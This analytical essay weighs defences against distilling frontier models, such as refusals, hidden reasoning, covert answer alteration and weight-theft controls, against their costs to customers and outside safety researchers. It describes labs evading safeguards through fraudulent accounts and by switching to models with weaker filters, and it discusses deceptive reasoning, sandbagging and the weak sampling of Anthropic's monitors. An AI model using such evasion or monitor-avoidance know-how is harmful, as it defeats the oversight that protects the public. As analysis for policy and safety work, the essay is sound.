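Capabilities spread most permanently through open release. A government can order a company to stop serving a model, as the United States did with Fable in June, but AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that no such order can withdraw open-weight models already distributed under permissive licences. Its examples include Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7-Code. Anyone who downloads such a model can also train away its refusals and run it without a filter.

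In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic is most concerned about a different danger, the use of AI by authoritarian states, and ranks misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons second. It says that whether a model's weights are open is irrelevant to the main concern, and that the most dangerous model "may be one that is trained in secret" and given only to the Chinese military and security services. If the main concern is a state that wants a weapon, the absence of refusals is irrelevant too, because the state would not want them anyway.

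There is some evidence of use by the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish every step from distillation to harm. SCSP says that DeepSeek and Qwen models have documented state uses and research, while MiniMax and Moonshot have only indirect ties. Its diagram of the path from a proxy service to a state system shows the general mechanism and doesn't trace any particular model.

Criminals and spies have also misused Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation and criminals who stole data from large companies. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks. So an unguarded student adds only the harm that its users couldn't already do with a guarded model. The difference still matters, because Anthropic eventually banned these people and passed information to the authorities, while nobody can ban someone who runs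 an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Zhipu gives up on Fable

The best evidence that a defence can change what a distiller does comes from Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills. Zhipu had already been distilling Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts, recorded the model's reasoning and sent the recordings back to Claude to clean up. Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through this cleaning process in ten days in June.

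Before releasing its next model, GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which a solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The company then needed a strong model to solve the challenges and provide training examples.

Zhipu tried Fable first. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier model development, and the service then automatically downgrades them, according to the South China Morning Post. A distiller who asks Fable for an exploit therefore doesn't get Fable's best answer. Anthropic says the safeguards degraded Zhipu's attack until Zhipu gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They used the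 other laboratory's model to solve the challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

Anthropic is the only source for this story, which makes its product look good. The story is still more convincing than a fall in the number of extracted tokens, because Anthropic describes a specific decision and the reason for it. Anthropic could plausibly have seen the switch, since one of its models was grading the other laboratory's answers. It also reports that an older Claude model was one of the easier targets, which is unflattering to Anthropic.

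Refusals in a single subject avoid a weakness of output perturbation, because they leave a distiller with no answers to clean, expand or repair with RL. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, so milder filters might not have deterred Zhipu. The refusals also covered only part of what a distiller could learn from Fable. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over into hacking, Zhipu could have learned something useful from Fable's answers to ordinary programming requests.

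Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use the new model to speed up their own work. But if Moonshot did distil Fable to make Kimi K3, as the White House alleged, the restrictions fell well short of preventing distillation outside the subjects they blocked.

### One provider acting alone

A distiller can take whichever route is quickest. Suppose a developer would reach some level of hacking ability in time *T*₀ if it could distil an undefended Fable. Once Anthropic defends Fable, the delay is

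$$\text{delay} = \min(T_{\text{Fable}},\, T_{\text{other}},\, T_{\text{own}}) - T_0$$

where *T*_Fable is the time it takes to distil the defended model, *T*_other the time using another company's model and *T*_own the time using only the developer's own RL and data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zhipu could reach a dangerous capability in four months by distilling an undefended Fable, in six by distilling another laboratory's model, and in twelve by its own training. If Anthropic's defence is perfect, Zhipu switches to the other laboratory's model and loses two months. If the other laboratory also blocks it, Zhipu loses eight. Most of the value of Anthropic's defence therefore depends on what the other laboratory does.

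This helps to explain why Anthropic urges other companies to adopt similar defences. The request also serves its commercial interests, since a company with strict filters loses fewer customers if its rivals have them too. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Zhipu did move. By August 2026 a writer at ai.rud.is considered Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer filters. The writer said so only in passing and gave no test results. If this opinion is even roughly right, Fable's safeguards did little to keep Zhipu behind, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months.

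A provider can go further than Anthropic did with Fable by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited organisations and says it has seen no attempts to distil it or the earlier Mythos Preview. But such limits can fail. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key through a flaw in a data collection platform. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

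### Transcripts and open-weight teachers

Even if every American provider blocked a subject, distillers could buy answers meant for somebody else, as SenseTime did. According to Anthropic, proxy services often save their customers' exchanges without telling them and sell the records to laboratories. If a provider lets an approved security researcher see detailed exploits, and the researcher uses an app that logs and sells conversations, a distiller can buy the material it couldn't get directly. Anthropic doesn't report a case like this.

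Open-weight models are a simpler substitute. A developer who uses one as a teacher needs no account, has no usage limit, and can read the model's full reasoning and the probability of every token. The probabilities provide the richer signal that Hinton and his co-authors used in 2015 and that commercial APIs now withhold. Defences applied through a provider's API cannot interfere.

It is still unclear whether open-weight models are good enough teachers. AI Central reports that GLM-5.2 matches or beats Claude Opus 4.8 on the reasoning benchmark BridgeBench, at about a tenth of the cost. One benchmark can't show that the models are equally good at hacking or biology. But a weaker model might still be good enough, because the strongest model isn't always the best teacher and the next student model may not need the best one.

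If Zhipu copies a dangerous skill from an American model and publishes the weights, other developers can copy that skill from Zhipu's model into their own without facing any defences. The time that matters for safety is therefore the time until the first such release. A defence that stops nine out of ten distillers may gain the provider a good deal of revenue but improve safety very little.

### Stealing the weights

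Defences against distillation make stealing a model's weights more attractive. According to ai.rud.is, they make it harder to get unguarded answers through the API, as do stricter identity checks and limits on customers who want none of their data kept. Anthropic's August Risk Report states that the company's weights are also becoming harder to protect, because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies and because AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences improve.

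LawAI objects to calling distillation "stealing" or "theft". The distinction matters here because stealing the weights would give an attacker all of Claude's abilities at once, which distillation does not. The stolen weights wouldn't include the classifiers, and because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different filters, anyone who stole one would have both. A defence that pushed a capable attacker from distillation to theft could therefore leave the public worse off than no defence.

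Anthropic lists ten controls against theft. They include approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, hardware security keys, and a limit on how fast data can leave the system. The speed limit works because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If an intruder could send out only one megabyte per second, copying it would take

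$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

which gives the company time to notice. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish its real limit or the size of its models.

Anthropic designed the controls to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, whom it says no developer of frontier models can currently stop. It withheld the caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

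There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to steal a model's weights because a provider blocked distillation. A company like Xiaomi, which bought its access through proxy services, may have neither the skill nor the willingness to do so. A state intelligence service might have both, but it would want the weights even if distillation were easy. Blocking distillation therefore adds risk only from attackers who could steal the weights but would otherwise have settled for distillation. Nobody knows how many there are, and the right response is probably to strengthen security along with the API defences rather than leave the API open.

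### How long the delay lasts

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones roughly indicate how much time is at stake. SCSP bases its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, using approximate values read off a chart.

| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 | about 3 |
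| November 2025 | about 9 |
| Mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 |

The best American model's score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, or about 1.2 points a month. At this rate, the lead was two to three months in January 2025, about seven in November and about four in mid-2026. The conversion is rough, because progress comes in jumps and the earlier scores are approximate, but the lead since R1 seems to have been less than a year.

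None of these numbers isolates the effect of distillation or of the defences against it. SCSP says that benchmarks can't separate what Chinese laboratories achieved by themselves from what they gained by distilling, and it credits the laboratories with real engineering progress. The timing is also inconclusive. The lead grew during 2025, although the American agencies say that DeepSeek was collecting outputs from American models until the middle of that year. The lead had shrunk by mid-2026, before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking on 31 August, so these figures don't measure the effect of Anthropic's newest defences.

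A general index is also a poor measure of dangerous capabilities. If Fable's refusals delayed the hacking ability of Zhipu's models by three months but did not affect their coding or mathematics, the index would hardly change. Comparing GLM 5.3 with the previous GLM model separately on hacking and on ordinary programming would be more informative. If the refusals worked, hacking should have improved less than programming. Even then, Zhipu's access to the other laboratory's model would make the result hard to interpret.

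AI Central expects that losing access to Claude's outputs will damage Chinese laboratories' long-term capacity to train against them. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest a smaller effect, at least from defences that only hide reasoning. In their experiments, summaries and RL recovered most or all of the benefit of full traces on hard problems. They didn't measure how much longer this would take a large laboratory. But extra rounds of RL take computing time, so a defence that fails to prevent copying may still slow it where chips are scarce.

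Whether a few months' delay is useful depends on what others do with the time. Anthropic initially kept its Mythos models from general release and started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos to secure critical software. Even one more month before an equally capable open-weight model appears could help these organisations prevent real damage, if they install repairs as well as find flaws. A few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because vaccines, laboratory controls and public health systems usually take much longer to improve.

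## What the defences cost customers and developers

These defences also affect customers who have never distilled anything, through blocked requests, extra programming work and lost features. Anthropic quantifies only a small part of this burden, the false-positive rate of its classifier against reasoning extraction, which is reportedly below 0.1%.

### Wrongly blocked requests

The source doesn't specify what the 0.1% is a share of. A false-positive rate usually means the share of honest requests that a classifier blocks. If so, at a rate of exactly 0.1%, the classifier would block 100,000 of every 100 million honest requests.

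The share of blocked requests that are honest depends on how common distillation is. The table below assumes 100 million honest requests and a classifier that catches an invented 90% of extraction attempts.

| Extraction attempts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
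| 100,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 92% |

If the defences drive most distillers away, most of the remaining blocks will affect honest customers, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

The average rate also doesn't show how unevenly the mistakes are spread among customers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists common triggers, such as asking Claude to fill in a scratchpad before it answers, or to put its reasoning in a labelled field of its output. Many developers adopted such prompts to get better answers or to keep records. The wording is often in a standing instruction or a tool description, which the developer's software sends with every request. 100,000 wrong blocks could mean one each for 100,000 customers, or 1,000 each for 100 customers whose products stop working.

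Anthropic's estimate for a different safeguard, Fable 5's restriction on frontier model development, gives some idea of how concentrated the effects are. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). If all organisations sent the same number of requests, the affected ones would have had at least 30% of theirs restricted. The real share is probably lower, because organisations that build models are likely to be heavy users. The estimate also includes requests that Anthropic meant to restrict.

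### Paying for a refusal

On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. The charge applies to blocks for reasoning extraction, biology and frontier model development, and Anthropic says it is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks that come before any output. It chose to charge in categories where it measures few false positives, so it presumably blocks honest cybersecurity work by mistake more often.

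If Claude refuses a request before writing anything, the customer pays only for the input. For a short question this is very little. But a coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so the customer could be charged for 100,000 input tokens when a request is refused late in a long task. The refused request also counts towards the customer's usage limits. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the part Claude has already written, which Anthropic advises developers to discard.

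The charge makes sense against a distiller who needs hundreds of attempts to get one trace. It is harder to justify to an honest customer, because Anthropic decides which requests to block, collects the money and is the only one who can measure the error rate. A customer whose request is mistakenly blocked as extraction can reword the prompt and, if that fails, contact support with the request's identification number.

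For some other categories, a developer can have the API retry a blocked request on another Claude model. If Anthropic charges for blocks in that category, the customer pays for both attempts. According to Anthropic, the second model has no access to the first one's private reasoning. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, so one mistaken block can leave a programmer with a weaker model for the rest of a debugging session.

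### Software that developers had to change

Preserved thinking, which checks that Claude's earlier reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it, also prevents some ordinary programming techniques. When a debugging session grows too long for the model to process, many coding agents replace the oldest messages with a summary, which developers call compaction. The summary changes the text that came before Claude's later reasoning, so the check fails and the API returns an error. Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software. Inserting reminders into earlier messages or changing the available tools mid-session can cause the same error.

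A developer can avoid the error by letting the API remove the affected reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can make Claude write many more tokens. The lasting solution is to use Anthropic's own features for compaction and changing tools, which are still in beta. They save the developer some work but make it harder to move the product to another provider's model.

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't need to change anything. Outside developers, some of whom compete with those products, do have to make changes. Newer developers also had less time to adapt. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, a start-up that opened its account in September 2026 had to deal with the check at once, while a rival with an older account didn't. Developers do benefit when a conversation stays unchanged, because the API can reuse more of its earlier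 processing, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

Deleting private information has also become more awkward. If a user pastes a password into a conversation and the developer later removes it from the stored history, Anthropic tells the developer to also remove every block of reasoning that came after the password. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning.

Other restrictions cause no error but can make the work slower or worse. A program might use Fable 5.1 for difficult steps and the cheaper Opus 5.5 for easy ones. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so it has only the visible messages to work from. Some models also lose access to earlier reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to an unlinked account. The account restriction protects honest customers as well as Anthropic, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use another account to extract private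 information from the encrypted reasoning.

Such checks can also malfunction. In January 2026, some requests failed because the API rejected the signatures on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own API and the Amazon and Google services that also offer Claude. Anthropic fixed the fault the same morning, though conversations from an eight-hour period could still fail if customers moved them between platforms. The incident came seven months before preserved thinking, and the report doesn't mention distillation.

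### Features that customers lost

Developers once used token probabilities to estimate how sure a model was, for instance so they could pass doubtful answers to a person. They also wrote the first words of answers themselves to make the model use a particular format. Many providers have restricted access to the probabilities, and Anthropic's newer models no longer accept prewritten openings, though Libon and colleagues don't say whether distillation was the reason for the second change.

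The loss of full reasoning traces probably matters more. A programmer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has to rely on a summary, which may leave out the mistaken assumption that led to the deletion. Customers still pay for the reasoning they can't see. Anthropic charges the same price for a block of reasoning even when it returns the block without readable text.

### Identity checks, excluded countries and stored data

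Some honest customers look like distillers even when their prompts are ordinary. For example, a start-up that moves a popular product from another provider's model to Claude could reach maximum usage on its first day, which the NSA, CISA and FBI treat as a warning sign.

An identity check can settle such a case without a ban, but students and new companies will find it harder to pass than established companies. Students and new companies are also the most likely to be checked, because Anthropic has tightened its checks on education and start-up accounts.

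Excluding a whole country is much cruder, because it shuts out developers whatever their intentions. A developer in Shanghai who wants help with a weather app can't buy Claude from Anthropic. The laboratories that Anthropic accused got past the same restriction with fraudulent accounts, but an ordinary developer would have to use a proxy service and risk having their conversations saved and sold.

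Providers can also require customers to let them store data. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to longform.social, and doesn't offer its usual exemption for customers who want nothing kept. A hospital or law firm whose contracts forbid storage therefore can't use these models, even though Anthropic says it uses the stored data only for safety and doesn't train on it. longform.social doesn't connect the rule with distillation, but a provider that deletes every conversation immediately would struggle to recognise a distillation campaign spread over several weeks.

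### Altering answers in secret

The American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that distillers get less from their campaigns. Unlike an error message, an altered response gives a customer no sign that something went wrong.

Anthropic has already done something similar in Claude Code. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code showed the API silently adding definitions of invented tools to the standing instructions in Claude Code sessions. They classify this as a defence against distillation but don't describe how it works or test its effects. A student model trained on recordings of these sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. Honest programmers might notice no difference, although the extra text takes up some of the model's attention and could occasionally cause mistakes.

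The argument for keeping defences secret is that distillers can learn from any defence they can see. A refusal shows which request the provider recognised, so the distiller can reword it and try again, as the laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests did. When Fable's safeguards visibly hindered Zhipu, it moved to other models. If Fable had given it plausible but inferior answers instead, Zhipu might have spent weeks collecting and training on them. A distiller who knows how a provider alters text can also filter out the altered examples.

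But distillers look for hidden changes too, according to the agencies. Suppose a provider's alterations reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%. A distiller who sends 200 problems with known answers would normally expect 180 correct, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 4$$

If only 160 are correct, chance is very unlikely to be the cause. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, the average account could have run this test in under six hours. A small company that asks Claude to review its contracts has no answer key and no reason to run such a test. A distiller is therefore much more likely to discover the alteration than a customer whom the provider has mistaken for one. Both would find it harder to detect changes that affect the reasoning but not the final answer.

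An altered answer also harms the misidentified customer more than a refusal does. After a refusal, the company can use another model or ask a lawyer. If it gets an altered answer, it may sign the contract, and it can't appeal because it doesn't know the answer was altered. The provider then misses complaints, which are one of the main ways it can learn that its detection is wrong.

### The reaction to Fable 5

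When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed a policy of covertly weakening some of the model's answers, which drew a public reaction. The policy appeared in a 319-page document on the model's safety. It targeted frontier model development, not distillation, for which Fable's safeguards were already visible. If Fable's classifiers flagged a request about building training infrastructure, for example, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. It could do this by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version of the model.

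The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Ball argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

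Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change didn't satisfy critics such as Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected to Anthropic keeping its best model for its own frontier research.

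The episode is good evidence that many technical customers prefer an open refusal to a worse answer. It doesn't show how they would react to secret alterations aimed only at suspected distillers, which might seem more acceptable to people who don't expect to be suspected.

### What customers are told

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, argues that the ban on competing models in Anthropic's terms is quite different from a model that deliberately does worse without any notice to the user. A customer can read the ban and decide whether to accept it, but can't tell which of the model's answers are below its usual standard.

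Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says that Fable has classifiers for suspected distillation. The developer guide adds that whenever the API switches to another model, it names the model that answered. These statements cover refusals and model changes, but not additions to a prompt, such as the invented tools, which became public through a leak.

A provider could tell all its customers that it may alter answers to suspected distillers, without saying how or to whom. Distillers would still not know exactly what to expect, but every customer who got a disappointing answer would have to wonder whether the provider had deliberately made it worse. Secretly watermarking the answers sent to suspected accounts would be much easier to justify. If the watermark leaves the quality of the text unchanged, a wrongly suspected customer still gets the answer they paid for.

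## What the defences cost outside safety research

Researchers outside the AI companies study whether models reason honestly, recognise tests and plan to deceive people. They face the same blocked requests and broken software as other customers, and some defences also remove what they want to study. Several published studies report how hidden reasoning limited their work, but it is much harder to find cases of researchers losing accounts to defences against distillation, or of altered answers spoiling an evaluation.

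### Models that studies had to leave out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, says models that think in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports this with tests in which monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

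Hidden reasoning leaves most outsiders with the worse method, and it limited even OpenAI's study. For comparison with its own models, OpenAI used three from other companies that return their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic was already selling newer Claude models when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, but it had begun to summarise their reasoning.

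Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, had to drop one model from the main part of their study. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and used critical questions to make each model defend both the reasoning that led to its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the main type of argument in the justification differed from the one in the reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. For example, a model might decide by weighing consequences and then justify its decision with a rule.

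OpenAI's API returned GPT-5.4's reasoning only as encrypted text, so researchers in one study couldn't assign 400 of their 7,200 planned scores or check whether GPT-5.4's justifications matched its reasoning. They scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on summaries of the models' reasoning, although they knew that a summary can misrepresent it.

The gap was larger in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a study of how models plan ahead in a game. Of the 27 entrants in its tournament, only 14 had readable traces. Eleven of those came from Chinese companies, and the other three were open-weight American models. The 13 without readable traces all came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outside researchers are therefore learning how models plan mainly from Chinese models, and the findings may not hold for the leading American ones.

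Preventing distillation is an important reason companies hide reasoning, though not the only one. According to Interconnects, it probably explains why Google quickly switched from showing Gemini's reasoning to hiding it. By then, some prominent early research on reasoning had already built on Gemini.

### Measuring honesty through a summary

A common test of honest reasoning is to slip a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the model's reasoning admits to using it. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model left it out or the summariser did. The researcher observes

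$$\text{observed rate} = m \times k$$

where *m* is the share of traces that mention the hint and *k* is the share of those mentions that survive summarising. Only someone with the original traces can separate the two. If *k* differs between companies, the researcher may even rank their models in the wrong order, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention the hint | 60% | 40% |
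| Mentions that survive in the summary | 50% | 90% |
| Mentions the researcher sees | 30% | 36% |

Model A is more honest, but model B looks better.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of broken promises, ran into the same difficulty. Models announced a move in a game and then chose one. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware the models were of deceiving the other players, from 1 if the reasoning didn't mention the announcement to 5 if the model considered, for instance, that nobody could observe its choice. The paper notes that some providers, including OpenAI, had already filtered the reasoning. If a filter removed a sentence about not getting caught, GPT-5.1 could mistake a deliberate lie for forgetfulness.

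METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has some early evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. It found that detailed traces helped a monitor catch deceptive behaviour more in GPT-5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to PulseAugur's *AI monitorability research shows reasoning traces boost detection of surreptitious behavior*. Summarising may be part of the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

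Access to full reasoning traces wouldn't solve the whole problem either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one model whose reasoning openly planned a cover story and another whose reasoning described its concealment as offering "a different perspective". A monitor could easily miss the second even with the full trace.

Outsiders sometimes disagree about what companies give them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what companies show people checking a model, lists Anthropic as returning raw reasoning to customers who request it and Google's API as returning only an encrypted signature. Henselmans and colleagues received summaries from both. The comparison may cover different models or settings from theirs, but a researcher who relied on it could mistake Claude's summaries for its raw reasoning in a published analysis.

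Encryption also rules out some experiments. Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning determines its answer by changing one step and seeing if the answer changes. They can do this with an open-weight model, but not with an encrypted block of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's check on edited conversations now hinders a related experiment, in which the researcher keeps the reasoning and changes the messages before it. No published study seems to report abandoning such an experiment, so for now these obstacles are inferred from how the defences are designed.

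### More requests for the same measurement

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model would answer "yes" when someone asks it to help conceal a fraud. If the API returns token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, one request is enough to read off a probability of, say, 1%. Without the probabilities, the researcher has to ask repeatedly and count. To estimate a probability *p* with a standard error of *s*, the number of requests is

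$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

Estimating a probability of 1% by repeated sampling, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, takes about 2,500 requests. A set of 200 such questions would take about 500,000, more than the 400,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi. One-word answers are cheap and almost useless for training, but the volume and repetition of the requests make the researcher look like a distiller. Withholding probabilities therefore makes honest researchers more likely to trigger another defence.

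Automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, produces similar traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes a method, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that keeps adjusting its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. The laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to extract its reasoning was also searching by trial and error. A provider can't easily tell red-teaming from extraction without knowing who is sending the requests.

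Research can also cover the same subject matter as distillation. The Frontier Model Forum calls eliciting and critiquing a model's reasoning a prime target for distillers. Henselmans and colleagues collected models' reasoning for research and then questioned the models about it.

Before companies began to publicise distillation campaigns, researchers were already worried about losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith safety testing, because some researchers feared suspension or legal reprisal. There is little public evidence of how often either has happened since. 0dev's *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses* reports that Anthropic banned a user who had been running evaluation software, then blamed a false positive in an automated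 classifier and said that it doesn't ban people for comparing models. 0dev is an obscure site, and its report doesn't establish that the classifier was meant to detect distillation.

If an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that OpenAI's classifiers rate as high-risk, it first gets errors and a warning email, according to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. These checks target hazardous information, not distillation. But because the penalty applies to the whole organisation, a mistaken flag on one red-teaming project could also cut off a university laboratory's other projects.

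### Training small models for research

Much safety research trains a small model on a large one's outputs. Qi and colleagues did this to show that training on harmless answers can weaken a model's refusals, and most of the experiments on defences against distillation use the same method. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the clause "absurdly broad" and argues that Anthropic could use it against any kind of AI research.

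The clause could also mean only that customers may not train models that compete with Claude, and a one-billion-parameter model built to study refusals hardly competes with it. As of February 2026, providers had not acted against smaller model builders, so researchers mostly face uncertainty. A company's lawyers can tolerate that more easily than a graduate student can, because a student who loses an account halfway through an experiment may not be able to finish it.

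New laws could increase the risk. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that lumping ordinary distillation together with what a few Chinese laboratories do would hurt American research, and suggests calling the laboratories' conduct jailbreaking or abuse instead. LawAI similarly recommends rules against illegitimate access to models, not against distillation in general. Such rules would still cover the fraudulent accounts and proxy services, but would pose much less risk to researchers using accounts in their own names.

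Outsiders also need to copy models to check companies' claims about their defences. An external auditor who shares Libon and colleagues' doubts about a company's tests could try a stronger attack, as Javaheri and colleagues did with reasoning summaries. But that involves training a student model on the provider's outputs.

### Evaluations of altered answers

Secretly altered answers could do more damage to an evaluation than to most other work, because the evaluator publishes the result and others act on it. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model can solve 55%, but the provider mistakes the evaluator for a distiller and alters the answers, so the model scores 45% and the evaluator reports that it is below the threshold. The evaluator can't detect the alteration by comparing this score with the model's usual one,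 as a distiller could, because the usual score is what the evaluation is meant to find out.

An alteration would also look like sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely and also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Without the reasoning, an evaluator who saw a suspiciously low score might be unable to tell whether the model or the provider had caused it.

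Nobody has shown that a provider's alterations corrupted a published evaluation, though an evaluator who didn't know about the alterations couldn't have reported them. There is better evidence that the possibility discourages researchers from using a model. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would secretly give weaker help with frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that, when the writer then asked friends who work on safety whether their research would be affected, almost none could tell, and they were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model properly.

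Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about a day, so the policy probably wasted little research time. The visible version still affects researchers. One commenter on the same post was using Fable to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notice. A reader complains under Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Fable's classifier flagged a question about why a niche 2012 paper had inspired so little later work. Both anecdotes concern a safeguard against frontier development, not distillation, but they show how an announced switch lets a researcher discard or repeat the affected result.

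### The safety case for hiding reasoning

Hiding reasoning also protects people. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) points out that a trace can contain users' data and other secrets, and that showing it can reveal harmful information or how a model decides to refuse. For example, a model might work out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning before declining to provide it, and anyone who could read the trace would still get the procedure.

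Another argument for keeping a model's reasoning private is that it helps the company's own monitoring. If customers could read the reasoning, the company would be tempted to train the model to sound polite and avoid alarming remarks. The model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better, and a monitor would lose its warning signs. A company that keeps the reasoning private has less reason to make it presentable. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on its models' reasoning. It also reports in its published safety documents how well monitors can use that reasoning, and has released test data so that others can run similar measurements.

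Hiding reasoning traces from customers removes one reason to train on how the traces look, but not every reason. Anthropic showed customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, yet its August 2026 Risk Report has a section about exposing that reasoning to pressure from grading during training, which thezvi says happened "quite a lot". A company could also publish reasoning traces without training on how they look, though customers' complaints would make this harder to keep up.

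The argument is also only as good as the monitoring. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 records of suspicious internal activity a week, after automated monitors have narrowed them down. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic of which the monitors sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, an incident spread over 100 requests would have a chance of

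$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%$$

of having even one request sampled, if the sampling were random. An outsider who could read more of the reasoning might catch some of what the company misses. In February and March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the ones it already knew about, thezvi adds.

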